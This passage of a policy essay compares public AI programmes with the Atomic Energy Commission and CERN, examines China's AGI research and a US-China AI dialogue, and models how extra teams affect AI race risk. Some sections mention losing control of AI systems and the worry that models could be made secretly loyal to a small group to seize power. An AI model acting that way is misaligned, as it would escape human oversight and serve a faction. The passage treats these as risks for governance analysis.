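But they are very small compared with the private laboratories. CSET put the capacity of Wuhan's AI computing centre at 400 petaflops in September 2024 and projected 30 exaflops for all the city's networks in 2025. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly one petaflop at the precision generally used for AI. If the Chinese figures use the same precision, the centre's capacity equalled that of about 400 H100s and the city's projected capacity that of about 30,000, less than a third of xAI's first cluster. Hannas and his colleagues would answer that the Wuhan method is meant to need less computing power. That could be true, but nobody has yet shown that the method leads to AGI.

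There is also no visible common command. Hannas and his colleagues identify two large state-funded groups, one around the Academy of Sciences and the other around BIGAI and the two leading Beijing universities, and other Chinese researchers study the brain as a route to AGI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found senior Chinese scientists who thought it unwise to rely on large models alone. A single project can pursue several methods, as the Manhattan Project did to produce bomb material, but that project had one general in charge. In his April 2025 speech, Xi called for an innovation system "led by enterprises", a phrase that Johnson himself quotes in a footnote.

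Much of CSET's evidence also comes from what the institutes publish about themselves, and directors who need public money have an incentive to promise AGI. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* adds support from peer-reviewed papers, which show that many credible Chinese scholars take the goal seriously but are weaker evidence that the Politburo does.

A secret project remains possible. The Washington Times (2025) reported that total Chinese spending on alternative routes to AGI is difficult to determine, even though Hannas had collected official funding plans. The best reason to doubt that a secret project exists is the shortage of chips. Training frontier models by the usual methods would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, and taking them from Alibaba or DeepSeek would weaken the companies that make China's best models. Officials could more easily direct one of those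 companies in secret, and outsiders might not notice for some time.

### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The two governments began talking about AI as part of their trade negotiations. A few days before Xi met Trump in Washington in late September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges". According to the White House, they agreed at the summit on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the dialogue will cover the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

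The two sides described the talks differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing also presented them as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). This wording suggests more interest in shared development than the American emphasis on incidents does.

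Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave the fullest description of the dialogue in a speech that Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November. He said the dialogue should protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command, and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. None of these measures would limit what either country may build or let one inspect the other's laboratories.

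Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports Xinhua's account, in which Xi said the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The quoted Chinese wording is broader and does not mention the military, so it is unclear whether Beijing thinks it made the promise Bessent described.

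At the same summit, Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that America led the world in superintelligence and would oppose any "globalist regulation" of it. Xi had said in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Xi and Trump expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

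The dialogue is weak evidence about whether China is running a state AGI programme. A government with a secret project could still want to hear about accidents and might want to know how the Americans test their models.

### How one country's programme becomes the other's evidence

The research on Wuhan is an American example of this. Hannas and his colleagues wrote in May 2025 that DeepSeek's success confirmed that China and the United States were in a race to build AGI, and presented the Wuhan projects as another way China might win it. When *Newsweek* profiled the report, Hannas said in CSET's *China's Next-Level AI Could Overtake US* that "we need to work quickly and smartly", and that billions more for data centres would not be enough without competing approaches. Hannas thus treated a Chinese city's plan for industry and social control as a reason for Americans to hurry, though he was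 asking for more varied research and did not call for a Manhattan Project.

Others have made stronger claims with less evidence. The Wire China notes that prominent think tanks have called for an AGI Manhattan Project, and that advocacy groups funded with technology money warn of Chinese superintelligence. OpenAI has also claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. This is roughly what the State Council wrote in 2017, but it is a claim about leading in AI. If listeners took it as a claim about AGI, OpenAI's competitors would have a harder time in Washington's budget debates.

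Chinese officials have made an argument loosely similar to Hannas's. The State Council opened the 2017 plan by saying that the major developed countries had made AI a strategy for national competitiveness and security and were rushing to issue plans, though it named neither the United States nor any particular programme. The Obama administration had published a national strategy for AI research the previous October. It was a civilian research plan, but a Chinese reader could easily see it as the start of a competition.

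US export controls have since given Beijing a more concrete reason to build. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the new five-year plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that the controls are pushing China to get more out of the chips it has, partly through a national network that pools computing power. Wuhan's computing centres, which CSET presents as the foundation of the city's AGI projects, are part of the same national effort.

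## The Atomic Energy Commission and CERN as precedents

EuroHPC, the oldest of the public computing programmes described so far, dates from 2018. Eight years is a short time to judge whether a public body keeps to its purpose, so this section looks at two older ones from nuclear science. The US Atomic Energy Commission inherited the Manhattan Project. It ran American nuclear research and built the country's warheads from 1947 until Congress abolished it in 1974. CERN, the physics laboratory behind the phrase "CERN for AI", has operated since 1954.

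### From the Army to a civilian commission

The US Army started the Manhattan Project in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. Contractors separated uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, while physicists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. The project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its height, most of whom did not know what they were making. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), a paper on how to tell when AGI is within reach of a similar effort, puts the project's peak spending at about 0.4 per cent of GDP. The same share of US GDP in 2020 would have been about $80 billion a year.

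After the war, the War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers run the atomic programme. Many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it, and Congress passed a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The resulting *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put five full-time commissioners in charge of the programme. The President would appoint them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Act required him to transfer to them all the government's fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and its atomic bombs, plants and patents.

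Parts of the Act would appeal to advocates of public AI. The Commission had to give researchers enough fissionable material for "widespread independent research", with or without charge, though never enough for a bomb. It could also distribute radioactive by-products, giving preference to research and medicine. It had to refuse or restrict any commercial licence that would foster a monopoly. The day after Truman signed the Act, the Manhattan Project shipped its first radioactive isotope for civilian use to a cancer hospital in St Louis. The Commission turned such shipments into a large programme.

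Congress made all of this subject to the "paramount objective" of defence and security, so the Commission's two purposes had a fixed order from the start. Its bomb factories were already running when it began.

### The growth of the arsenal

In early 1947 the Commission probably had parts for only seven bombs, none fully assembled, according to an Energy Department history in an archive kept by ICAAD, a human rights group. The official count for the end of that year, in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), is 13. The count rose to 299 in 1950, 1,169 in 1953 and 18,638 in 1960. In 1960 alone the Commission built 7,178 warheads, or about 20 a day.

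The stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967 and was still 28,537 in 1974, when Congress abolished the Commission, according to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) estimates that the United States has made about 66,500 nuclear weapons. The yearly figures that the department released in 1993 add up to more than 53,000 for the Commission's lifetime, roughly four-fifths of that estimate.

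The Act made this growth easy. The Commission could make weapons only with the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year, and he also decided how much fissionable material it would produce. Congress meant this as a check on the Commission, but it left the size of the arsenal to the official whom voters would blame if the country fell behind. The armed forces also had a Military Liaison Committee, which the Commission had to keep fully informed. The committee could appeal the Commission's decisions to the President through the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy. Hospitals and universities had no similar way to complain that bombs were taking too much of the Commission's attention.

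The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The Commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of civilian experts chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, advised against it, and three of the five commissioners also opposed it. Truman overruled them in January 1950. The Commission's largest new task was now one that most of its members had opposed, although Congress had not changed the law.

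The Soviet test sped up a nuclear buildup that the wider Cold War had already started. The US stockpile had almost quadrupled between 1947 and 1948, when the government still believed it had a monopoly.

By the definition used here, the Commission did not drift, because Congress had put defence first in the founding text. It also kept up its civilian work, paying for particle accelerators, supplying isotopes to hospitals and founding Brookhaven National Laboratory, where most research was open. But the civilian clauses of 1946 shaped the agency less than a reader might have expected. A public AI programme whose statute put security above access could also end up shaped mainly by security, without breaking its own rules.

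### Secrecy under civilian control

Congress put atomic research under civilian control but kept much of it secret. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. This information was secret until the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Lawyers call it "born secret" because it is secret without an official having to classify it, and even a private citizen's own idea could be covered.

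Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could bring life imprisonment or death, if a jury recommended it. Anyone who needed access to the data first had to undergo an FBI investigation into their "character, associations, and loyalty". The Act also barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that there were international safeguards. This shut out even Britain, a partner in the wartime project.

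A history of classification on the Federation of American Scientists website describes the Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy rules as a continuation of the Manhattan Project's rigid controls. It adds that the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor were the only American statutes to set up a programme for restricting information. The secrecy continued after the Commission was abolished. In 1979 the government obtained a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although its author had worked from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The US Code, as reproduced in Casemine's *42 U.S.C. § 2161* (2017), still contains a policy of controlling restricted data.

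The Atomic Energy Commission offers public AI a warning about accountability. It was accountable on paper, since its commissioners answered to an elected President and a special joint committee of Congress. But the public could not judge how well this arrangement worked, because for most of the Commission's existence people did not know how many bombs there were. The government did not publish the totals for 1949 to 1961 until 1993.

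### Why Congress abolished the Commission

The Commission did not end because of the arms race. Under the 1946 Act it owned nearly all fissionable material and the plants that made it, which left no room for a private nuclear industry. In 1954 Congress let companies build and own reactors under licence from the Commission, and gave the Commission the job of helping the new industry grow. The law's policy clause calls for strengthening free competition while keeping defence as the "paramount objective" (text on govinfo).

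The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and decided whether each reactor was safe, and critics said it was too lenient. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission's procedures did not comply with the new environmental law, and at hearings in 1972 several of its own experts doubted its standards for emergency cooling systems. The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 split up the Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a research agency took over both the promotion of nuclear power and the weapons. That agency became part of the Energy Department in 1977, which is why the department that runs the Genesis Mission is also responsible for nuclear warheads.

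This conflict of interest is separate from the problem of militarisation, and it applies to Sitaraman and Pascal's plan, in which the government would both run an AI stack and regulate private AI companies. An agency that ran its own models would have reason to be lenient about a fault they shared with private models, or strict with a competitor. Giving the two roles to separate agencies would reduce the problem, as it eventually did for reactors.

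### CERN's convention

Twelve European governments agreed to found CERN in 1953, partly to rebuild a field in which they had fallen far behind the United States. They dealt with military work in Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953):

- CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements".
- It must publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or otherwise make them generally available.
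- It must confine itself to a list of activities, mainly laboratories for research on high-energy particles and international cooperation in nuclear research.

The list matters as much as the ban, because anyone who wanted CERN to take up a new field would have to show that the work was on the list as well as peaceful.

The first two rules have not changed. They appear in the original agreement, which the British government printed in its treaty series (FCDO, 1960), and a 1971 revision of the convention kept them. Slovenia accepted the same words when it ratified the convention, according to its official gazette (Uradni list, 2025).

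The rest of the convention makes Article II hard to get around. Any amendment needs the written acceptance of every member state. Each state has one vote in the governing Council, so a large contributor like Germany cannot outvote Slovenia. Contributions are based on national income, on a scale the Council revises every three years. A state that falls too far behind on its payments loses its vote. The director-general and staff may not take instructions from any government. CERN may accept gifts only if their conditions are consistent with its purposes. The Council must publish an annual report and audited accounts.

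This protection has limits. Article III lets a member state withhold any information that it considers sensitive for its own security. The ban applies to CERN itself and does not prevent a member's weapons laboratory from reading the published results. CERN has kept to its purpose, but it has no power over what governments do with physics.

### Politics at CERN

Governments have still used CERN for political ends, most visibly in deciding who has access. During the Cold War its physicists worked with Soviet colleagues, including at the Serpukhov accelerator south of Moscow from the late 1960s. Russia later became an observer at the Council, though never a member. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 the Council suspended that status and let the cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists affiliated with Russian institutes lost access. The Council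 kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, an international organisation in Russia, despite Ukraine's objections.

CERN's decision changed the answer to only one of the four questions, who may use the resource. CERN took on no military work against Russia and still had to publish its results, so a physicist in Moscow could read them. But the decision shows that a ban on military work does not guarantee that an institution will stay out of a conflict between states. A public AI body with the same rules might close its computers to a country's researchers and still accurately call itself civilian.

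### What differs between them

The two institutions differ in at least five ways:

| | Atomic Energy Commission | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose in the founding text | Defence first, civilian uses second | Listed research only, no military work |
| Publication | Secret until released | Required |
| Governments in control | One, with the President deciding on weapons | Twelve at first, about twice as many now |
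| Military value of the output | Very high | Low |
| Rival | The Soviet Union, which had the bomb from 1949 | Other laboratories, competing for discoveries |

All five differences would have helped keep CERN civilian, so two cases are not enough to tell which of them did. Other projects could copy CERN's convention, but it may not be the reason. The founders gave up little by renouncing military work, because high-energy particles were not much use to an army. As far as the public record shows, no member has ever tried to use CERN's machines for military work, so the rule against it is untested.

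Brookhaven and Los Alamos both belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, under the same law and the same President, but Brookhaven did mostly open research while Los Alamos designed warheads. This suggests that the military value of the work mattered more than the wording of the statute. Brookhaven was also one of CERN's main rivals. The two laboratories built large accelerators at about the same time and competed for Nobel prizes without either turning to weapons, so rivalry alone does not militarise a programme. The Soviet Union was dangerous to the United States because the two countries were competing over weapons.

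CERN's biggest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, took about ten years to build at an average of $475 million a year, according to Levin and Maas. They attribute the gap between the collider and the Manhattan Project mainly to strategic urgency. The CERN for AI proposed by the Centre for Future Generations would initially cost at least €10 billion a year, more than 20 times the collider's average annual cost. CERN's record is not evidence that governments would share a bill that large without asking for anything of military use in return.

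A government that founded a public AI laboratory could copy CERN's purpose clause, voting rules and independent staff, but the laboratory's work would have more military value than particle physics, because armies already use frontier models. CERN can publish particle measurements with little risk, whereas publishing a frontier model's weights would make the model available to every rival and criminal. The Public AI Network wants permanent public goods and open access, and at the frontier these aims conflict with security much more than they ever have at CERN.

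Levin and Maas argue that states can cooperate on AI without much risk while AGI looks distant. Once they see a clear engineering path to it, a "runway", each would be tempted to race ahead of the others, and their attitude to openness could change suddenly. Physicists had no such path to a bomb in 1932, when even a project with a huge budget would probably have failed, but they had one by 1942. If this is right, the openness of a public AI programme today is weak evidence of how its government would treat the programme once a runway appeared.

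### Criticism of the nuclear analogy

Many people in AI already compare it to nuclear technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared himself to Leo Szilard, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, and Sam Altman often cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for regulating AI. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published on the day of the White House Accord, Rebecca Gibbons (2026), a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argues that such comparisons are taking policy in the wrong direction. She examines the analogy in three areas: command and control, safety, and the idea of a Manhattan Project itself. She concludes that the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A crash programme against a rival would give it little time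 or space to do so.

She does find the analogy useful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and the heads of the leading AI companies decide almost as freely whether to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. Most Americans are uneasy about the President's power to launch first, and members of Congress have proposed limits on it. She notes that the comparison is inexact because a missile does its damage directly, while a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it.

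Her point also weakens Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a government project, which relied partly on the danger of leaving superintelligence to the head of a company. The US government also gives one person, the President, the final say over nuclear weapons. The 1946 law helped establish this arrangement by requiring the President's consent to build bombs, which its drafters saw as protection against the generals. Moving control of AI from a company to the White House might still leave it with one person.

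Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article from the same month on the limits of the analogy. According to a summary by the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, the article grants that nuclear technology and AI are both powerful, hard to control and useful for good and harm. But it says governments can track uranium much more easily than the components of AI. States built the bomb, while private companies build AI and move faster than regulators. AI also has uses in almost every industry, and no event like Hiroshima has turned fear of it into lasting political support for oversight. The article adds that people who cite nuclear control as a success overrate it, since some of its achievements are still in dispute.

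An opinion piece in Mint treats ownership as the decisive difference, calling the two undertakings "polar opposites" because the US government started and oversaw the atomic project. This is accurate history but a weaker guide to the future, because a state project need not begin in a government laboratory. Levin and Maas pointed out that a sprint to AGI could consist of secret support for private companies, spread over many sites. They also thought in 2020 that such a sprint would cost more than the private sector could afford. Private AI investment has grown enormously since then, so a government may now have less to contribute in money than in legal powers, security and access to chips.

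The historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, has a more general objection. He thinks that people reach for history when they are uncertain and pick stories that end well, such as an arms race that the superpowers managed and the West won. The stockpile figures support him to some extent. Some Americans remember the Cold War as a success, but during it their government built up an arsenal of more than 31,000 warheads, and nobody knew at the time that the conflict would end without a nuclear war.

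Parts of the comparison still hold despite these criticisms. The Commission's history shows that a civilian agency can be as secretive as an army, and that a president facing an armed rival can overrule the civilians he appointed. Neither lesson depends on physical similarity between a warhead and a model. The comparison fails on control of materials. In 1946 Congress could make one agency the owner of all the fissionable material in the country, because there was little of it and making more required enormous plants. A similar law could cover the largest data centres, but anyone who obtained a model's weights could copy them in minutes and run them on far fewer chips than it took to train the model.

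## Does a public programme limit the private labs or add a competitor?

No government is known to have built a model that competes with the best private ones. Nick Bostrom wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that he knew of no national government running a frontier AGI project as of June 2025, and the Genesis Mission has not changed that. So nobody has seen how private labs react to a public rival. Advocates of public AI expect such a rival to restrain the companies, while critics of a state project expect it to make everyone develop AI faster. Both could be right, because they have different programmes in mind.

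### What a counterweight needs

Advocates hope that public AI will act as a counterweight to private labs in several ways, which need very different amounts of capacity. The simplest is to give users an alternative. A hospital that dislikes a company's terms, or cannot afford them, could use a public service instead. The public body would need enough GPUs to serve its users, but it could run an open-weight model instead of training its own. Britain's £2 million contract with Doubleword does roughly this for officials. A model somewhat behind the frontier is good enough to translate a letter or summarise a patient's notes, but a firm that needs the best available model for difficult software would still have to buy it from a private lab.

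A public service can hold prices down only if it can serve a large part of the market, because once it is full, the next customer has to go back to the companies. It also competes only with models of roughly similar ability, so a public model that lags by a year would limit what companies can charge for year-old abilities, but not for their newest model. The programme that Sitaraman and Pascal describe is cheaper, because the government is the customer and needs only enough capacity for its own work.

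A government that wants to judge companies' claims about their models needs specialists, computing power for tests and access to the models. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects independent testers to need controlled access to a model and perhaps its weights. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models without training its own.

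Public money can also pay for research that companies neglect. Much of this, such as work on languages with few speakers, can be done on modest machines like those the NAIRR shares among about 900 teams. Some safety research needs more computing power. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that if methods for correcting bad behaviour keep working as models grow, this may be evidence that AI is fairly easy to control. To test whether the methods keep working, researchers need models of several sizes, including the largest.

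A government therefore needs a frontier model for only two of these jobs: holding down the price of the newest models and studying behaviour that appears only in the largest ones. It could do this research on a company's model if a law or contract gave its scientists enough access.

Law could also help keep prices down. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note by the research nonprofit Forethought, suggests requiring the leading developer to offer cheap access to models close to its best. The developer might also have to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, a measure that includes gains from better algorithms. If the raw compute used in leading training runs grows fourfold a year, a tenfold difference equals about 20 months of growth, or less when algorithmic progress is included. If the rule let a public body buy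 such a model and run it at cost, the public would have a model perhaps a year behind the best without the government having to train it.

### A model of the race

The worry about adding a competitor has a formal version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams that are trying to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Their model has five quantities:

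- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If it is small, a team gains a lot by cutting corners. If it is large, the most skilled team usually wins anyway.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
- *e* is enmity. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

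The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is ε/*n*, because the team would have won one time in *n* anyway and now runs the extra risk on those occasions. The race settles where gain and cost are equal and no team can do better by changing its own safety alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium:

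*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If μ is at least *e* × *n*, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

### When an extra team matters

If μ = 2 and *e* = 1, skill matters somewhat and the teams are bitter rivals. Five companies would each choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would be 60 per cent. If a government entered a sixth team with the same aims, safety would fall to 0.33 and the chance of disaster would rise to 67 per cent. Adding a third team to two would raise the chance of disaster much more, from zero to 33 per cent.

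Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With the same values, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 6 | 67% | 71% | 72% |

I chose the values for illustration, so the percentages are not forecasts. The pattern is more useful than the numbers. Ignorance is always safest, and in this example each new team adds less risk than the one before.

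Real laboratories publish test scores for their models, so they are probably closer to the right-hand column than to the left. In that column, only the leader and the runner-up matter. A runner-up that trails by Δ can win only by setting its safety level Δ below the leader's. This isn't worth the extra danger as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader settles at that level, or at complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

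Suppose μ is 3, the teams are still bitter rivals, and the two best companies have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.0. The gap is 0.8, so the leader takes a 20 per cent risk. Adding a state laboratory with a capability of 0.5 does not change that risk. A state laboratory at 1.5 cuts the gap to 0.3 and raises the leader's risk to 70 per cent. At 2.8, the state laboratory would lead by 1.0 and could be completely safe. A strong second place is therefore the most dangerous position for a public programme, while a modest civic programme probably makes little difference.

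The effect of adding a team also depends on enmity and on how much skill matters. If the five companies in the first example had an enmity of 0.4, they would all choose complete safety, and a sixth team would bring the chance of disaster to 17 per cent instead of 67. Extra teams can even reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

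### What the model leaves out

The model has no regulator, though a reader of LessWrong's *ai arms race* page suggested that Armstrong add one. As a rough illustration, suppose a regulator made every team keep its safety at 0.8 or higher. With nobody's capability known, μ = 2 and *e* = 1, all the teams would settle at 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20 per cent whether there were three teams or six. A government that entered a team but also enforced this rule would leave the race much safer than five companies with no rule. The difficulty is that the regulator would have to measure safety.

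Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same payoff after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this assumes a disaster harms every team equally. A government might fear a disaster more than a company does, since a company cannot lose more than it owns. But fear may not slow anyone down. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the advantage of being first is large enough that players race however big the shared catastrophe would be.

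In the model only the winner's AI can go wrong, but a laboratory in third place could also lose control of its system. If each project independently had a 5 per cent chance of losing control, the chance of at least one failure would be 23 per cent with five projects and 26 per cent with six. An extra project therefore adds this kind of risk even if no project hurries.

The teams in the model all want to win, but a public programme doesn't have to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines an actor as racing if it mainly wants to speed up its own AI development to reach AGI before others. The US-China Commission's proposal clearly meets this definition. The federal model that Schneier and Sanders wanted does not, though their mention of international competition shows how it could come to. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that governments should stop AGI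 altogether by capping the computing used for AI. He wants developers to build controllable tools instead, partly through new kinds of public and nonprofit development. A public programme of that kind would not be competing to reach AGI.

A state can also change other teams' capabilities. If it published the weights of a strong model, as LAION wanted, the companies and countries that trail the leader could catch up. That would weaken the leader's hold on the market, as a counterweight is meant to do, but it would also leave the leader less time to be careful. These aims of public AI conflict at the frontier, but not for a model that is two years behind.

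### Adding a project or merging the existing ones

Armstrong and colleagues advise encouraging teams to merge. Many people who want a national project mean a merger of this kind, but a government could also leave the companies alone and build its own laboratory alongside them.

The likely cost helps to show whether a public programme would limit the private labs or add a competitor. Building on an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that rapid scaling could continue until at least 2030, Belfield writes that a training run could by then be 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. Its data centre would need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) estimates that the Apollo programme took about half a per cent of American GDP in its peak years, much the same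 as the Manhattan Project. That share is now roughly $150 billion a year, more than 300 times what the Energy Department spent on the Genesis Mission in its first year. With $150 billion a year, the government could pay for such a data centre within a few years.

A government that funded a project of this size would have a laboratory as large as any company's, but not the only one. Belfield thinks the very biggest technology companies could also afford such a project, though it would amount to "betting the company". To have the only frontier laboratory, the government would have to take over the companies' chips and staff or stop them from training, which would require legal power as well as money. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let a government project absorb so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that people dispute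 whether this is feasible, especially without Congress or the courts.

Belfield's proposal would first add a competitor and then limit the private labs. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would agree on a pilot project and train one frontier model together. If the pilot went well, they would build larger clusters and only then merge the remaining private and national projects into the partnership, partly by giving it first claim on the best chips. Belfield wants the pilot to work with the companies, which would soften the competition. Still, if the plan stalled after the pilot, there would be one more frontier project than before.

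Merging the American laboratories would also leave the Chinese ones as competitors. When nobody knows any team's capability, the chance of disaster depends on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them. Four teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1, so a merger that halved the number of teams but doubled the enmity between them would not reduce the danger.

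### The debate on a single Western project

In a note they call rough, Forethought's researchers expect that putting all Western AGI development into one project would reduce racing among Western laboratories, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete with each other, and regulation could calm a race between several projects. Companies also compete on safety, by examining each other's systems or publishing safety research, at least when customers want safe products and can recognise them.

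A single national project could either ease the race with China or intensify it. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might get further ahead and then be able to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might centralise in response, or try to hold the Americans back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. It might also be harder to pause, since its founders would have justified it by the need to beat China.

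Forethought is similarly unsure whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to protect and could get the best government protection. But it would also attract more serious attacks, possibly earlier, and if it grew large enough, it would have more staff and buildings to guard than several small projects. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require them to have it.

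Forethought worries most about concentration of power. A single project would face no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its abuses, and it would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would also work closely with the White House. The researchers fear that someone could secretly make its models loyal to a small group, or use them to seize power. To limit these risks, the project's founders could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and forbid it to buy political advertising or invest in the media. But a monopoly would sell to the public only as long as the policy lasted, without the competition that forces companies to do so.

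Their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", though they are very uncertain. Events since 2024 have weakened some of their premises. They thought the government could fairly easily regulate a harmful race between Western laboratories, but by the autumn of 2026 the main federal agreement was the voluntary White House Accord. They also said that centralising would look better if China lacked the computing power to keep up, and Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips.

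The argument about power has held up better. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026 because it was a separate company, and the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers because there were several. Neither would have been possible in a single project. I think this is enough to support Forethought's conclusion, though someone who thinks the risk of losing control of AI is much higher than the researchers' estimate of below 10 per cent could reasonably disagree.

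Forethought's researchers also dispute that a single project is inevitable. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can enter, split the revenue and still cover its costs. The government will want to be involved for security reasons, but it can work through contracts and partnerships, as it does with defence companies.

### Sabotage and the ability to stop

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that a national project to build a decisive advantage would invite rival states to sabotage it, by cyberattack or by force. They describe a standoff, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state holds back because it knows the others can disable its project.

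Barnett and Scher doubt that such a standoff would be stable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects uncontrolled AI development to end in catastrophe. States would have to be able to see and damage each other's projects, so security would need to keep out terrorists but not rival governments. A project that followed Aschenbrenner's advice and shut out Chinese spies would undermine the standoff, and Beijing might feel pressure to act before the project was finished.

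Like Forethought, Barnett and Scher do not want the United States to race towards AGI in a national project. They list seven ways it could fail, including war, theft by terrorists or hostile states, loss of control and an authoritarian power grab. They judge that a national project would lower the risk of misuse compared with today's light regulation, but raise the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule. They rate the risk of losing control as high in both cases.

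But they see one advantage in centralising. If all American frontier work were in one place, the government would have fewer developers to coordinate when it wanted to slow down or stop. The project could even switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a worldwide halt. They are right that one project would be easier to stop than several, but a president might not give the order, and Forethought's point about a project founded to beat China applies here. Mandatory licensing might give the government much the same power without a merger, although the government would have to enforce the order on several companies at once.

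### Safety rules inside one project

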